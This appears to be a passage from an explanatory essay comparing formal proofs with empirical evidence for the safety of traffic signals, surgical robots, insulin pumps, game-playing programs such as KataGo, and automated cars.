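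Road authorities already protect against this failure with separate hardware. *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), a guide from the Kansas City area's regional council (MARC), explains that every intersection has a conflict monitor that overrides the controller when it detects an unsafe condition. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Flashing Operation* specifies that all the signals should then flash red, which means drivers must stop and proceed only when the way is clear. For temporary signals, the Federal Highway Administration's *Interpretation Letter 4(09)-10(I)* (2011) recommends a monitor but lets highway agencies use another adequate safeguard, such as a worker on site who can intervene.

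The monitor works like the checker on the tank's pump. A learned or otherwise unverified controller can choose the timings, and the monitor still prevents conflicting greens. But it checks the electrical signals, not what drivers see. Jefferson County's *Knowledge Base* notes that accidents and strong winds occasionally turn a signal head so that the wrong drivers can see its light.

The monitor also doesn't stop anyone from driving through a red light. A short period with every light red helps with drivers who enter late. A car crossing a 25-metre junction at 10 metres per second takes 2.5 seconds, so three seconds of red in all directions give it time to clear the junction if it entered just before its light turned red. A car that enters five seconds later can still hit someone. A proof could rule out such a collision only by assuming that drivers obey the signal, or at least never enter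 more than a certain time after it turns red.

### Verified timings for a small network

Preventing congestion is harder because the controller has to account for the length of every queue. *Traffic Network Control from Temporal Logic Specifications* (Coogan, Aydin Gol and colleagues, 2014) computes signal timings from requirements in linear temporal logic, such as "the queue on this road eventually falls below 30 cars and stays there". The model's state is the number of cars on each stretch of road. When a road's light is green, the number of cars that leave it in one time step is the smallest of the number waiting, the most that can cross in one step, and the number that fit on the roads ahead. In the model, new arrivals stay within known limits, and fixed fractions of drivers turn each way.

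The method divides the possible queue lengths into boxes and works out which boxes the network could reach next from each one. This is manageable because each queue affects any other in only one direction:

- More cars on a road that feeds this one never shorten its next queue.
- More cars on the roads ahead can block its exit, and never shorten its queue either.
- More cars on a neighbouring road fed by the same junction can hold up everyone behind them, so fewer cars reach this road. They never lengthen its queue.

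The computer finds the longest possible next queue on a road by setting every other queue to whichever end of its range makes this one longest. It finds the shortest by making the opposite choices. With one range of arrivals for each road, a ten-road network needs 20 calculations for each box and signal setting. Methods that track more general shapes need exponentially more operations as the number of roads grows.

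The test network had ten roads and four junctions. Coogan and colleagues required each of the main road's four sections to eventually stay at or below 30 cars, and every cross street to keep getting green lights. At one junction, each green also had to last at least two 15-second steps, for example to give pedestrians time to cross. The program used 408 boxes and took about 47 minutes to produce a controller. In simulation, a simple fixed schedule repeatedly let three sections of the main road fill up, whereas the new controller kept them clear, as the proof guaranteed. The cross-street requirement doesn't limit how long a driver waits, but users can add deadlines.

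It is easier to model a larger road network than to find a controller for it. *Sparsity-Sensitive Finite Abstraction* (Gruber, Kim and Arcak, 2017) models a 51-road network by using the fact that each queue depends only on nearby roads. But finding a controller that kept every road below 80 percent of its capacity took 2.5 minutes for 12 roads and 4.3 hours for 15. If every three additional roads multiplied the time by the same factor, 18 roads would take more than two weeks and 21 about five years.

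### A timetable that needs no sensors

Sadraddini and Belta (2017), in *Formal Synthesis of Control Strategies for Positive Monotone Systems*, did not use the boxes and handled a network of 53 roads, 14 junctions with traffic lights and four motorway entrances. They required the network to stay free of congestion. As long as it does, adding cars to one road never shortens a queue anywhere, so the program only has to consider the heaviest permitted traffic.

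A junction of two one-way roads, one from the north and one from the west, shows how the proof works. Steps last 15 seconds. A green light releases up to 6 waiting cars per step, and at most 2 new cars arrive on each road. At the start, 4 cars wait on the north road and 2 on the west road. If arrivals are as heavy as possible, two steps bring the queues back to where they began:

- With the north light green, the north queue goes from 4 to 2 and the west queue from 2 to 4.
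- With the west light green, the north queue goes from 2 to 4 and the west queue from 4 to 2.

Repeating these two steps forever keeps both queues at 4 cars or fewer. Lighter traffic can't make either queue longer, so the timetable works for every permitted pattern of arrivals and needs no sensors.

For the large network, a solver took less than six seconds to find a timetable that repeats every five steps. A method that divided each road's range into only two parts would have needed 2^53 boxes, or about 9 quadrillion. Success depends heavily on the limits on traffic. In one scenario, the search for a five-step timetable succeeded when up to 3 cars per step arrived on each of two roads but failed when up to 4 did, though a longer timetable might still exist.

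Sadraddini and Belta also tested a controller that measures the queues and replans at every step. It must always leave a way back to the verified timetable, much like the stored plans in the simulated F-16s. It reduced delays and took at most 0.8 seconds to plan a step. All the results come from simulation, as in the other two studies.

Splitting the network into parts can extend such proofs to larger networks. *Compositional Abstraction-based Synthesis for Networks of Stochastic Switched Systems* (2019) combined local controllers for a road model with 200 cells, and *Symbolic Models for Infinite Networks of Control Systems* (2021) covered a model with infinitely many cells. These models have a very regular structure, which a city's streets usually lack.

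### The max-pressure rule

The timetable for the two-road junction fails if traffic shifts. Suppose an average of 4 cars per step arrive from the north and 1 from the west. Alternating lights release at most 3 cars per step from the north on average, so the queue there grows by about 1 car per step. The junction has enough capacity, since a green light can release 6 cars per step and only 5 arrive in total, but the north road needs more green time.

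Max-pressure control adjusts traffic lights without information about average demand. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 1992 method for routing data through radio networks. Wongpiromsarn and others in 2012 and Varaiya in 2013 independently adapted it to traffic lights.

The rule follows from trying to keep the sum of the squared queues small. Let x₁ and x₂ be the north and west queues, and let V = x₁² + x₂². If a cars arrive on a road with queue x, and its light could release s cars, the squared queue changes by at most:

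2x(a − s) + a² + s²

Here s is 6 for a green light and 0 for a red one. The controller can't affect the arrivals, and exactly one light is green at each step, so the a² and s² terms don't depend on its choice. This limit on the change in V is therefore lowest when the controller maximizes x₁s₁ + x₂s₂, which at this junction means giving green to the longer queue.

In a network, cars that leave one queue usually join another, which increases that queue's square. The general rule therefore uses the difference between the queues before and after the junction. For each permitted movement, the controller calculates:

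(queue before the junction − average queue after it) × cars released per step

The average is weighted by the fraction of drivers who turn each way. The controller adds up the results for each set of movements that can have a green light together, and picks the set with the highest total, called the pressure.

To see why the queues stay under control, compare max-pressure with a controller that knows the average demand of 4 and 1. It could give the north road green three quarters of the time and the west road one quarter, enough to release averages of 4.5 and 1.5 cars per step. At every step, max-pressure makes x₁s₁ + x₂s₂ at least as large as that mixture does on average. The average change in V is therefore at most:

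2(4x₁ + x₂) − 2(4.5x₁ + 1.5x₂) + K = K − (x₁ + x₂)

K accounts for the squared terms. If no more than 6 cars ever arrive on either road in one step, K is at most 3 × 36 = 108. V then tends to fall whenever more than 108 cars are waiting in total, and the long-run average number waiting is at most 108.

Varaiya's theorem extends this argument to networks of any size. It guarantees a bounded long-run average queue whenever demand is strictly within capacity. Demand meets this condition if some mixture of signal settings could serve every movement faster than cars arrive. If demand exceeds capacity, no controller can keep the queues bounded. For example, if arrivals average 4 and 3 cars per step, 7 cars arrive per step and at most 6 can leave, so the total queue grows by at least 240 cars an hour on average. *Distributed Traffic Signal Control for Maximum Network Throughput* (2012) proves a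 similar theorem that also requires spare capacity.

### Where real streets differ

The theorem scales so well partly because it guarantees less than the temporal-logic controllers do. It limits an average rather than the longest queue. It also assumes that roads have unlimited room, so a limit of 108 waiting cars is of little use if each road holds only 40.

The original rule can also fail when roads are full. Suppose 60 cars wait on a road that holds 100, and the road ahead is full with 40. The difference is 20, so this movement may get a green light even though no car can move. Al Asif and colleagues describe newer versions that compare the fraction of each road that is occupied, which here gives the movement a negative score (0.6 − 1 = −0.4). Another version accounts for limited room on roads inside the network. Its stability proof shows that queues on the roads leading into the network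 stay bounded, but it assumes that those entry roads have unlimited room.

Changing the lights also takes time. If each change wastes 3 of the 15 seconds, a controller that switches at every step releases only 4.8 cars per step instead of 6. It then cannot keep up with a demand of 5 cars per step, which would be within capacity if changing the lights took no time. The theorem also assumes that the fractions of drivers who turn each way stay fixed, but Al Asif and colleagues point out that drivers change their routes in response to traffic and accidents. A controller that speeds up one road may attract more cars to it.

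Most of the evidence for max-pressure's performance comes from simulation. Al Asif and colleagues describe two street trials from 2020. In one, a version based on travel times reduced travel times by 4 percent compared with an optimized fixed schedule. In the other, a version using crowdsourced delay data at seven junctions in India and Indonesia generally reduced delays compared with fixed timings, but it ignored congestion on the roads ahead. Neither trial tested the rule in Varaiya's theorem, and shorter delays at a few junctions can't show that queues would stay bounded across a city. The trials do show that similar controllers can work with the imperfect data available on real streets.

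### False traffic data

Controllers that use data from vehicles save the cost of road sensors. Al Asif and colleagues describe a 2026 version of max-pressure that uses positions reported by cars. It has a stability proof even when only some cars report, but in simulation it performed worse when very few did or when the share varied widely between roads.

An attacker can also disrupt signals that rely on reports from vehicles. Security researchers have shown in simulation that false reports from a single vehicle can cause long delays at such a junction. At the two-road junction, an attacker who invents 50 waiting cars on the north road can keep the north light green. If 2 cars per step arrive from the west, a west road with room for 40 fills up in five minutes. The conflict monitor would not stop this attack, because the lights never conflict.

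On railways, false signals that stop trains are less dangerous than those that let them proceed. In August 2023, saboteurs in Poland halted about 20 trains by broadcasting an emergency stop command over the radio. Passengers were delayed, but the trains stopped as designed. A false report that an occupied section is empty would be far more serious, and proving the interlocking's logic correct would not prevent it.

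If a road junction's queue reports turn out to be false, it can fall back on an alternating timetable that uses no traffic data. This timetable reduces the west queue by at least 2 cars every two steps, provided that no more than 2 cars arrive per step. It takes about nine minutes to bring the queue down from 40 cars to 4. To limit the damage before anyone notices the false reports, engineers can also set a maximum time for any red light, which the controller must respect regardless of the queues reported.

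## Surgery and insulin delivery

Living tissue moves, bleeds and differs from one patient to the next, so a proof about medical equipment is easiest when it covers only the equipment, such as where a robot may move a surgical tool. A proof about an insulin pump is harder because the model has to include the patient. For most of what happens in an operation, nobody has a model good enough to base a proof on.

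### Keeping a tool inside a boundary

At the base of the skull, the eye sockets, ear canals and major arteries and nerves lie close together (Carnegie Mellon University, 2013). One experimental robot for skull-base surgery holds the tool together with the surgeon. It senses how hard the surgeon pushes, and it moves the tool at a speed proportional to the force. Before the operation, the surgeon marks out the permitted region with planes called virtual fixtures, and the software is supposed to stop the tool at each one. Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues (2013) set out to prove that it does in *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm*.

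The software let the tool move freely in the middle of the region and slowed its movement towards a plane within a distance D of that plane. At distance d, it removed the fraction 1 − d/D of the tool's speed towards the plane. The tool therefore approached at half speed at distance D/2. At the plane it could move no closer, but it could still slide along the plane. If there were several planes, the software applied their corrections one after another.

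The attempted proof exposed two problems. The first was that the controller can take up to 18.2 milliseconds to react. A tool moving at 200 mm per second covers 3.6 mm in that time, enough to cross a slow zone 3 mm wide.

The second problem arises where planes meet at an acute angle. Suppose a horizontal floor and a plane sloping up from it form a 30-degree corner, and the tool is deep in the corner, touching the slope. The surgeon pushes it horizontally into the corner at 10 mm per second. The algorithm makes no correction for the floor, because the tool isn't moving down. It then corrects for the slope by removing the part of the motion that would go through it. The remaining motion is along the slope and takes the tool down through the floor at 4.3 mm per second. Handling the planes in the opposite order would send the tool through the slope instead. The designers had noticed an irregularity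 at acute angles but did not know whether it mattered in practice. In *Formal Methods for Robotic System Control Software*, Kouskoulas, Platzer and Kazanzides (2013) prove that a simplified version of the algorithm is safe when there is only one plane, and therefore no corner.

The corrected rule multiplies the tool's whole velocity by one factor k between 0 and 1. For each plane, the software predicts how far the tool would travel towards it before the next update. If the tool is 0.05 mm away and would travel 0.2 mm, k can be at most 0.25. The software then sets k to the lowest limit among all the planes.

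Let d be the tool's distance from a plane and a the distance it would travel towards that plane at full speed. At a fraction k of full speed, the new distance is d − ka. If that is zero or more for one value of k, it is also zero or more for every smaller value, so slowing the tool for one plane cannot push it through another. The drawback is that a tool pressed against a plane sticks there instead of sliding along it.

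The proof covers any number of planes at any angles. It has 140 main cases and 156,024 steps, and a laptop checked it in 70 minutes. The model is small, with three coordinates for the tool's position, three for the surgeon's force and a clock, and it doesn't include the patient. It also assumes that the controller has correct information about how the force will change during the 18 milliseconds until the next update. The model therefore doesn't cover a sudden jerk in that interval, although engineers could include one if they had a limit on how fast the force can change.

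The proof covers the algorithm, not the program that implements it, and it assumes that the planes are in the right place. If the patient's head shifts by 2 mm after the surgeon has set the planes, the tool can stop exactly at a plane and still be 2 mm inside a nerve. Moving every plane inwards by 2 mm would prevent this, but it would narrow a 5 mm passage to 1 mm.

Flat planes are also a crude description of anatomy. Li, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Anatomical Mesh-Based Virtual Fixtures for Surgical Robots*, replaced them with a surface of almost a million triangles, which their software could process 180 times a second. This method made cuts in skulls more accurate, but the evidence comes from tests rather than a proof. *Safety-Ensured Robotic Control Framework for Cutting Task Automation in Endoscopic Submucosal Dissection* (2025) criticises virtual fixtures in general for lacking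 formal guarantees and uses barrier functions to keep a cutting tool away from neighbouring tumours. The 2013 proof does provide a formal guarantee, but only for flat planes.

### Robots that operate on soft tissue

With a virtual fixture, the surgeon still performs the operation. Other researchers have built robots that carry out parts of an operation on soft tissue, and have tested them on animals, removed organs and artificial models.

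The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) sewed together the cut ends of pigs' bowels in what *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2021) describes as the first autonomous keyhole surgery in living animals. The robot generated several plans for the stitches, an operator chose one, and the robot carried it out. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a review, reports that STAR operated on four live pigs and that it spaced its stitches more consistently than expert surgeons. But in living animals it placed only 66 percent of stitches correctly at the first attempt, according to *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer*. Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig* adds that STAR needed specially marked tissue and followed a rigid plan.

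A later system learned from recordings of surgeons. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one neural network to choose the next step and describe it in words, and another to turn those words into movements. The first network could also correct the second's mistakes. The system succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders in the test. Healthcare in Europe's *Robot performs realistic surgery without human help* reports that it also worked when the starting position was changed and when dye made the tissue look bloody.

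The task was only the clipping and cutting part of a gallbladder removal, and the organs were outside the body, so they did not bleed or move with breathing. Kim and colleagues report no human intervention, while *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* mentions "only routine help from humans". The robot succeeded in all eight attempts, but at 95 percent confidence its true failure rate could be as high as 31 percent.

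In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations on four rabbits. A robot running a program trained on these recordings then removed the appendix from three of four other rabbits, cutting the tissue with an electric current. In the fourth, the robot's left arm started in an awkward position and a safety limit stopped it before the program could act, so the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits in this test survived the week of observation.

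In each rabbit, the surgeon placed the instruments, pressed a key to tell the program which phase the operation was in, and could take over at any time. Software meant to recognise the phase from the video matched the surgeon's choice only 25 percent of the time. In the three successful operations, the program controlled the instruments for a total of 66 seconds.

Yee and colleagues also found that imitating surgeons more accurately can make a program less safe. They compared 31 designs in simulation, and the one that predicted the surgeon's movements most accurately was among the most dangerous. As they let more of the neural network adapt during training, its average prediction error fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of runs in which an instrument strayed more than 10 mm from its entry point in the body rose from 6 to 69 percent.

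### Why a proof doesn't cover the tissue

Soft tissue changes shape with every touch, so a model has to track many points in it. A model that represented a small block of tissue by 1,000 points would have 6,000 state variables, three for each point's position and three for its velocity. Verification tools have handled far larger linear systems, but tissue does not behave linearly, its stiffness varies from patient to patient, and a cut changes which points pull on one another. Yee and colleagues simulated organs with typical stiffness values rather than values fitted to the real tissue. They used the simulator to compare designs and did not treat it as a reliable prediction of surgery.

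Much of the anatomy is also hidden. Partial observation generally makes control harder, and in surgery it can make a safety requirement impossible to meet. Suppose two patients look identical through the camera, but an artery lies 1 mm below the surface in one and 5 mm below in the other. The operation requires a cut 3 mm deep. A controller that has only the image must treat both patients alike, so it either cuts the artery in one or operates on neither.

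Another sensor can help if it shows the artery, but it adds its own errors. *Towards Vacuum-Assisted Robotic Needle Interventions* (2026) describes a robot that used ultrasound to guide a needle to drain fluid from around the lungs or take a tissue sample. The robot completed 45 of 50 trials. The failures came mainly from choosing the region on the ultrasound image and getting the needle there without a collision, rather than from the mechanisms that collected the fluid and tissue.

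*Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy*, a review of autonomous surgery, lists breathing, gut contractions and organs with similar textures among the difficulties. A model could treat the movement from regular breathing as a bounded disturbance, but bleeding is harder to include because it can start suddenly and hide its source from the camera. Stopping the robot doesn't stop the bleeding, so there may be no safe state to fall back on.

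Removing a tumour adds the problem of specifying how much tissue to cut. A wider cut is less likely to leave cancer behind but removes more healthy tissue, and no formula determines how to weigh these harms against each other. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) counts only three studies in which a robot autonomously removed a three-dimensional tumour-like mass.

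### Insulin pumps

People with type 1 diabetes produce no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated pump reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and calculates how much insulin to deliver. Glucose below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl) can lead to unconsciousness, and levels that stay above 300 can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

The pump can add insulin but cannot take it back. According to Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2017), in *Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model*, a dose has its greatest effect after two hours and can keep acting for seven. They studied a simple controller that switches between five delivery rates, including zero, according to the sensor reading. Their patient model has ten state variables, such as the insulin under the skin and the glucose in the blood, and the proof covers one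 night under these conditions:

- The patient eats 50 to 90 grams of carbohydrate at the start and nothing more for 12 hours.
- Glucose starts anywhere between 120 and 160 mg/dl.
- Each sensor reading can be wrong by up to 10 mg/dl in either direction.

Over 144 five-minute steps, the program calculated a range containing every possible glucose level in the simplified model. When the sensor reading could call for more than one delivery rate, the program followed each possibility and merged the results to keep their number manageable. Each run took about five minutes of computation or less.

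With the first set of delivery rates, Chen and colleagues proved that glucose would never fall below 70 mg/dl, but not that it would stay below 300. With a second, mostly higher set, they proved both. Neither set met their third requirement, that glucose be between 70 and 180 mg/dl during the last two hours, when the patient wakes up.

These results apply to a single virtual patient, because the model uses one published set of parameters. Chen and colleagues also replaced the equations for digesting a meal with a simpler curve. The curve peaks at about 0.10 units of glucose per minute for each gram eaten, and they estimate its error at up to about 0.03. They accepted this error because the original equations are also approximate, but a strict proof would have to allow for it.

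*Linearization based Safety Verification of a Glucose Control Protocol* names differences between patients and nonlinear dynamics as the main obstacles to verifying larger models. In *Glycemic Safety Tube*, Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026) cover such differences with a much simpler patient model, which has three state variables and main parameters that can lie anywhere within known ranges. Meals can come at any time without warning, provided they don't add glucose faster than a set limit. If the pump is strong enough to outweigh the largest meal and the body clears insulin quickly enough, the theorem guarantees that glucose stays within the chosen range (70 to 180 mg/dl in their tests).

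The lower limit is harder to guarantee. At 70 mg/dl, the controller can only stop the pump. With the average parameters in the paper, the patient's own metabolism then raises glucose by only 0.28 mg/dl per minute, so the guarantee holds only if the insulin still in the body lowers glucose more slowly than that. Real doses go under the skin and reach the blood slowly, so insulin may keep entering the blood after the pump stops. The three-variable model leaves out this delay.

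Singh and colleagues tested the same controller on a simulator with 13 state variables, which the theorem does not cover. In six virtual patients given three unannounced meals, glucose never fell below 70 mg/dl. It was between 70 and 180 mg/dl for 93.4 percent of the time on average, and above 180 mg/dl for the rest, about 95 minutes a day. The theorem rules out levels above 180 mg/dl for the simpler patient model.

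Other researchers have used verification tools to adjust controllers. *Automated Synthesis of Safe and Robust PID Controllers for Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2017) calculated controller settings and the largest meal each controller could safely handle. *Automated Synthesis of Safe Digital Controllers for Sampled-Data Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2019) designed controllers for a patient model with nine state variables over 24 hours. *SENTIL* (2026) examined a simulated pump while varying six characteristics of the patient and the sensor's noise. Making the controller respond 24 percent less strongly to high glucose restored safety across the whole range tested.

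### What clinical trials add

A clinical trial includes what the models leave out, such as exercise, illness and forgotten meals, but only as far as these happen to the participants. In 2019, Brown and others reported a six-month trial of Control-IQ, an automated insulin system, in 168 people with type 1 diabetes. Participants using the system had glucose levels between 70 and 180 mg/dl for 71 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for those with a sensor and a pump without automated control. Users still had to tell the system about their meals. The 93.4 percent in Singh and colleagues' test is higher, but it comes from six virtual patients on a fixed menu.

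Nobody in the trial had a severe episode of low glucose. However, the 112 people who used the system did so for only about 56 years in total, so the true rate could still be as high as one severe episode per 19 years of use, at 95 percent confidence. One of the 112 developed ketoacidosis. A blocked or loose tube can cause ketoacidosis whatever dose the controller sets, and neither Chen and colleagues' model nor Singh and colleagues' includes such a fault.

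Trials can also miss rare combinations of events. In *Model-based falsification of an artificial pancreas control system*, Sankaranarayanan, Kumar and colleagues (2017) connected unmodified control software to a simulated patient and searched for failures. The software stops the pump when it predicts low glucose, and according to Chen and colleagues, it had already been through outpatient trials. The search found patterns of sensor error that made the predictions wrong, so the pump kept running when it should have stopped. It found no case in which the software ordered too much insulin while glucose was already low, though a search can miss failures.

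### Matching the evidence to the task

The logic inside a medical device is often easier to verify than its effect on the patient. In Yee and colleagues' robot, the cutting current requires a strong enough signal from the program, two requests in a row, closed jaws, an armed system and the operator's permission. The jaws were closed in all 108 recorded samples of cutting. A model checker could prove that the current never flows unless the sensor registers the jaws as closed, whatever the neural network requests, but it could not prove that the tissue between the jaws is the appendix.

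| Task | What a proof can establish | What still needs evidence from patients |
|---|---|---|
| Tool limits | The tool stays inside the marked region | The region matches the anatomy throughout the operation |
| Device logic | The device acts only when its rules allow | The rules are right, and the sensors report the truth |
| Insulin dosing | Glucose stays within limits for the modelled patients and meals | Real patients and meals fall within those limits |
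| Operative judgement | Very little, without a usable model or specification | Almost everything |

Experiments on removed organs can show that a robot can handle real tissue, and animal experiments add breathing, bleeding and recovery. Neither can show how often human patients would be harmed. To show with 95 percent confidence that a robot makes a fatal mistake in fewer than one in 1,000 operations on people, researchers would need about 3,000 such operations without a fatal mistake, and they might have to start again after a major change to the software. A proof of the tool limits would still hold after such a change as long as the software that enforces them stayed the same.

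## Opponents, open roads and conversation

Surgery lacks several of the conditions for a proof, so we can't tell from it which missing condition matters most. Checkers and Go are a cleaner test because the rules never change, chance plays no part, and both players see the whole board. The only difficulties left are the opponent and the number of possible positions.

### Checkers

*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) proved that checkers is a draw if neither player makes a mistake. The proof includes a strategy that never loses with either colour, whatever the opponent does. In control terms, the strategy is the controller and the opponent's moves are the disturbance.

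Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, five times the number of grid cells for the ten connected tanks. The search covered only about 10^14 of them. A strategy needs a reply to every move the opponent might make, but only one move of its own in each position. If both players always have 8 moves to choose from, ten turns can go 8^10 ways, or about a billion. Once a strategy fixes one player's five moves, only the opponent's five choices can vary, which gives 8^5 = 32,768 sequences.

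The program also worked backwards from the end of the game, calculating the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion positions. It started with a single piece and added one at a time. The search from the opening could stop whenever it reached one of these positions. Checkers suits this method because players must capture when they can, so the number of pieces falls quickly.

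The project began in 1989, stalled in 1996 and resumed in 2001, when newer computers repeated seven years of work in a month. The result still depends on a very long computation being free of errors. Schaeffer and colleagues ran consistency checks, and some of the computations have been independently confirmed, but this is not the kind of proof that Lean checks. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) later showed by computation that Othello, with about 10^28 positions, is also a draw.

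### Go

Go on a full-sized board has about 10^172 positions, far too many for this approach. The strongest programs combine a neural network, which learns from games against itself which moves look promising, with a search through some of the possible continuations. This training covers the positions that good play tends to produce, but a proof would also have to cover replies that no good player would choose.

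Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to find such replies to KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, to play against it. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. The adversary started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

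The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a fixed rule based on provably safe groups of stones. For example, an opponent can never capture a group that encloses two separate single points, because it would have to fill both, and a stone on either one cannot survive while the other is empty. The rule let KataGo pass only when all its remaining moves lay inside territory secured by provably safe groups. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

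A second adversary exploited a different weakness by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a smaller group and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. This adversary won 97.3 percent of games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, which is more than it needs to outplay any human. At 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games.

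Human amateurs could beat the adversary. But a Go expert on the research team learned the ring trick from its games and used it to win more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. The expert even won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* For the first, KataGo's developers had added ring positions to its training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds of training an adversary and then retraining KataGo to beat it. For the third, they built a new Go program around a transformer, a different type of neural network. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

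| Defence | Adversary | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (May 2024 version) | Uses a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Last in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer network | Uses a variant of the ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Some of the defences made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won only 4 percent of games when the defended program examined 4,096 positions per move, and the retrained programs rarely lost to the adversaries they had trained against. But small changes to the ring, which make little difference to a human defender, brought the weakness back. Another adversary, which didn't use the ring, won 91 percent of games against a December 2023 version of KataGo examining 512 positions per move. It got KataGo to give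 away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating a board position then stopped KataGo from recapturing.

Recent evidence is weaker. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, won a three-game match against KataGo. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026) called Shin the first human to defeat it, although the expert who used the ring trick had beaten it years earlier. According to Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), Shin had a two-stone head start and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. Shin won the deciding game with solid play that avoided fights, so that game is not evidence for or against the ring weakness.

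A month later Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves. Sanyan Caijing's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reported the remark without any game records. His claim fits the earlier findings, but it is much weaker evidence than a test against a current version.

Like the ten connected tanks, Go is very large but not open-ended. A player has at most 361 points to choose from, or can pass, and the rules determine exactly what follows. A program solved the game on a 5-by-5 board in 2002. The opponent is just as hostile on the small board, so it is the size of the full board that prevents a proof. KataGo was strong against ordinary opponents but could still lose to replies it had never learned to handle.

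### A safe distance between two cars

Most drivers are not trying to cause a crash, but nobody can list everything that might happen on a road. Engineers can still prove something if they assume limits on what other people do. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains a set of driving rules, known as RSS, that aims to make collision avoidance a mathematical theorem. Researchers at the company Mobileye proposed it in 2017. When one car follows another, RSS requires a distance of at least:

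d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car accelerates at a or less, and then it brakes at b or more. The front car brakes at B or less. If the formula gives a negative number, the required distance is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is one second, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The worst case is then:

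- The rear car travels 21 metres before it brakes, and by then its speed is 22 metres per second.
- It travels another 60.5 metres while braking to a stop.
- The front car stops within 25 metres.

The safe distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. The rear car doesn't have to predict when the front driver will brake. Like the saboteur at the tank's inlet valve, a hostile driver can pick the worst moment and the proof still holds, as long as the braking stays within the limit.

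The proof fails if one of the numbers is wrong. If the front car hits a wall and stops instantly, the rear car needs 81.5 metres. If ice halves the rear car's braking, it needs 117 metres. If its sensors can overestimate the gap by up to 3 metres, adding 3 metres to the distance restores the proof. But no margin helps if the sensors fail to detect the front car.

Other drivers can also make the gap unsafe. If someone cuts in 30 metres ahead, the automated car must brake until it has restored the distance, and it may hit the other car before then. RSS therefore aims for a weaker guarantee, which *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes as the car not causing an accident, rather than never being in one. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) notes that the rules would prevent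 all collisions if everyone on the road followed them.

The need for cooperation is clearest when two cars approach each other in the same lane. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which formally verifies the rules for both directions of travel, explains that both cars share responsibility for avoiding a collision. With the numbers above, each car needs up to 81.5 metres to stop, so 163 metres is enough if both brake. If one driver has fallen asleep, no distance is enough, because that driver's car can keep going and hit the other car even after the other has stopped.

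A model that allowed for any human behaviour would avoid these assumptions, but it would make city driving impossible. The automated car needs up to 29 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, so it could not drive at that speed on a busy street if any pedestrian within that distance might step into its path. Traffic is open-ended in a way that Go is not, because the proof depends on a limit on human behaviour, and that limit comes from a judgement about what is reasonable rather than from the rules of a game or the capacity of a pump.

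### The robotaxi record

Robotaxi crash records are a different kind of evidence, because they reflect everything that a proof assumes away. Waymo, the largest US operator, had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury. The 82 percent corresponds to 841 fewer crashes, so Waymo's cars were still in about 185 injury crashes, or roughly one every 1.5 million miles.

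These figures include every crash, regardless of fault. They include crashes in which a driver hits a stationary robotaxi, even though the robotaxi would not have broken any RSS rule. They therefore show how often people get hurt, which is what a passenger is likely to want to know.

The numbers for the worst crashes are small. Waymo's safety data page reports 94 percent fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers would have had over the 220 million miles up to March 2026, a reduction of 47. That implies about 3 such crashes instead of 50. If the human figure is right, the true reduction is at least 84 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Deaths are even rarer, at a little over one per 100 million miles for US drivers, so even 270 million miles is too few for a reliable comparison.

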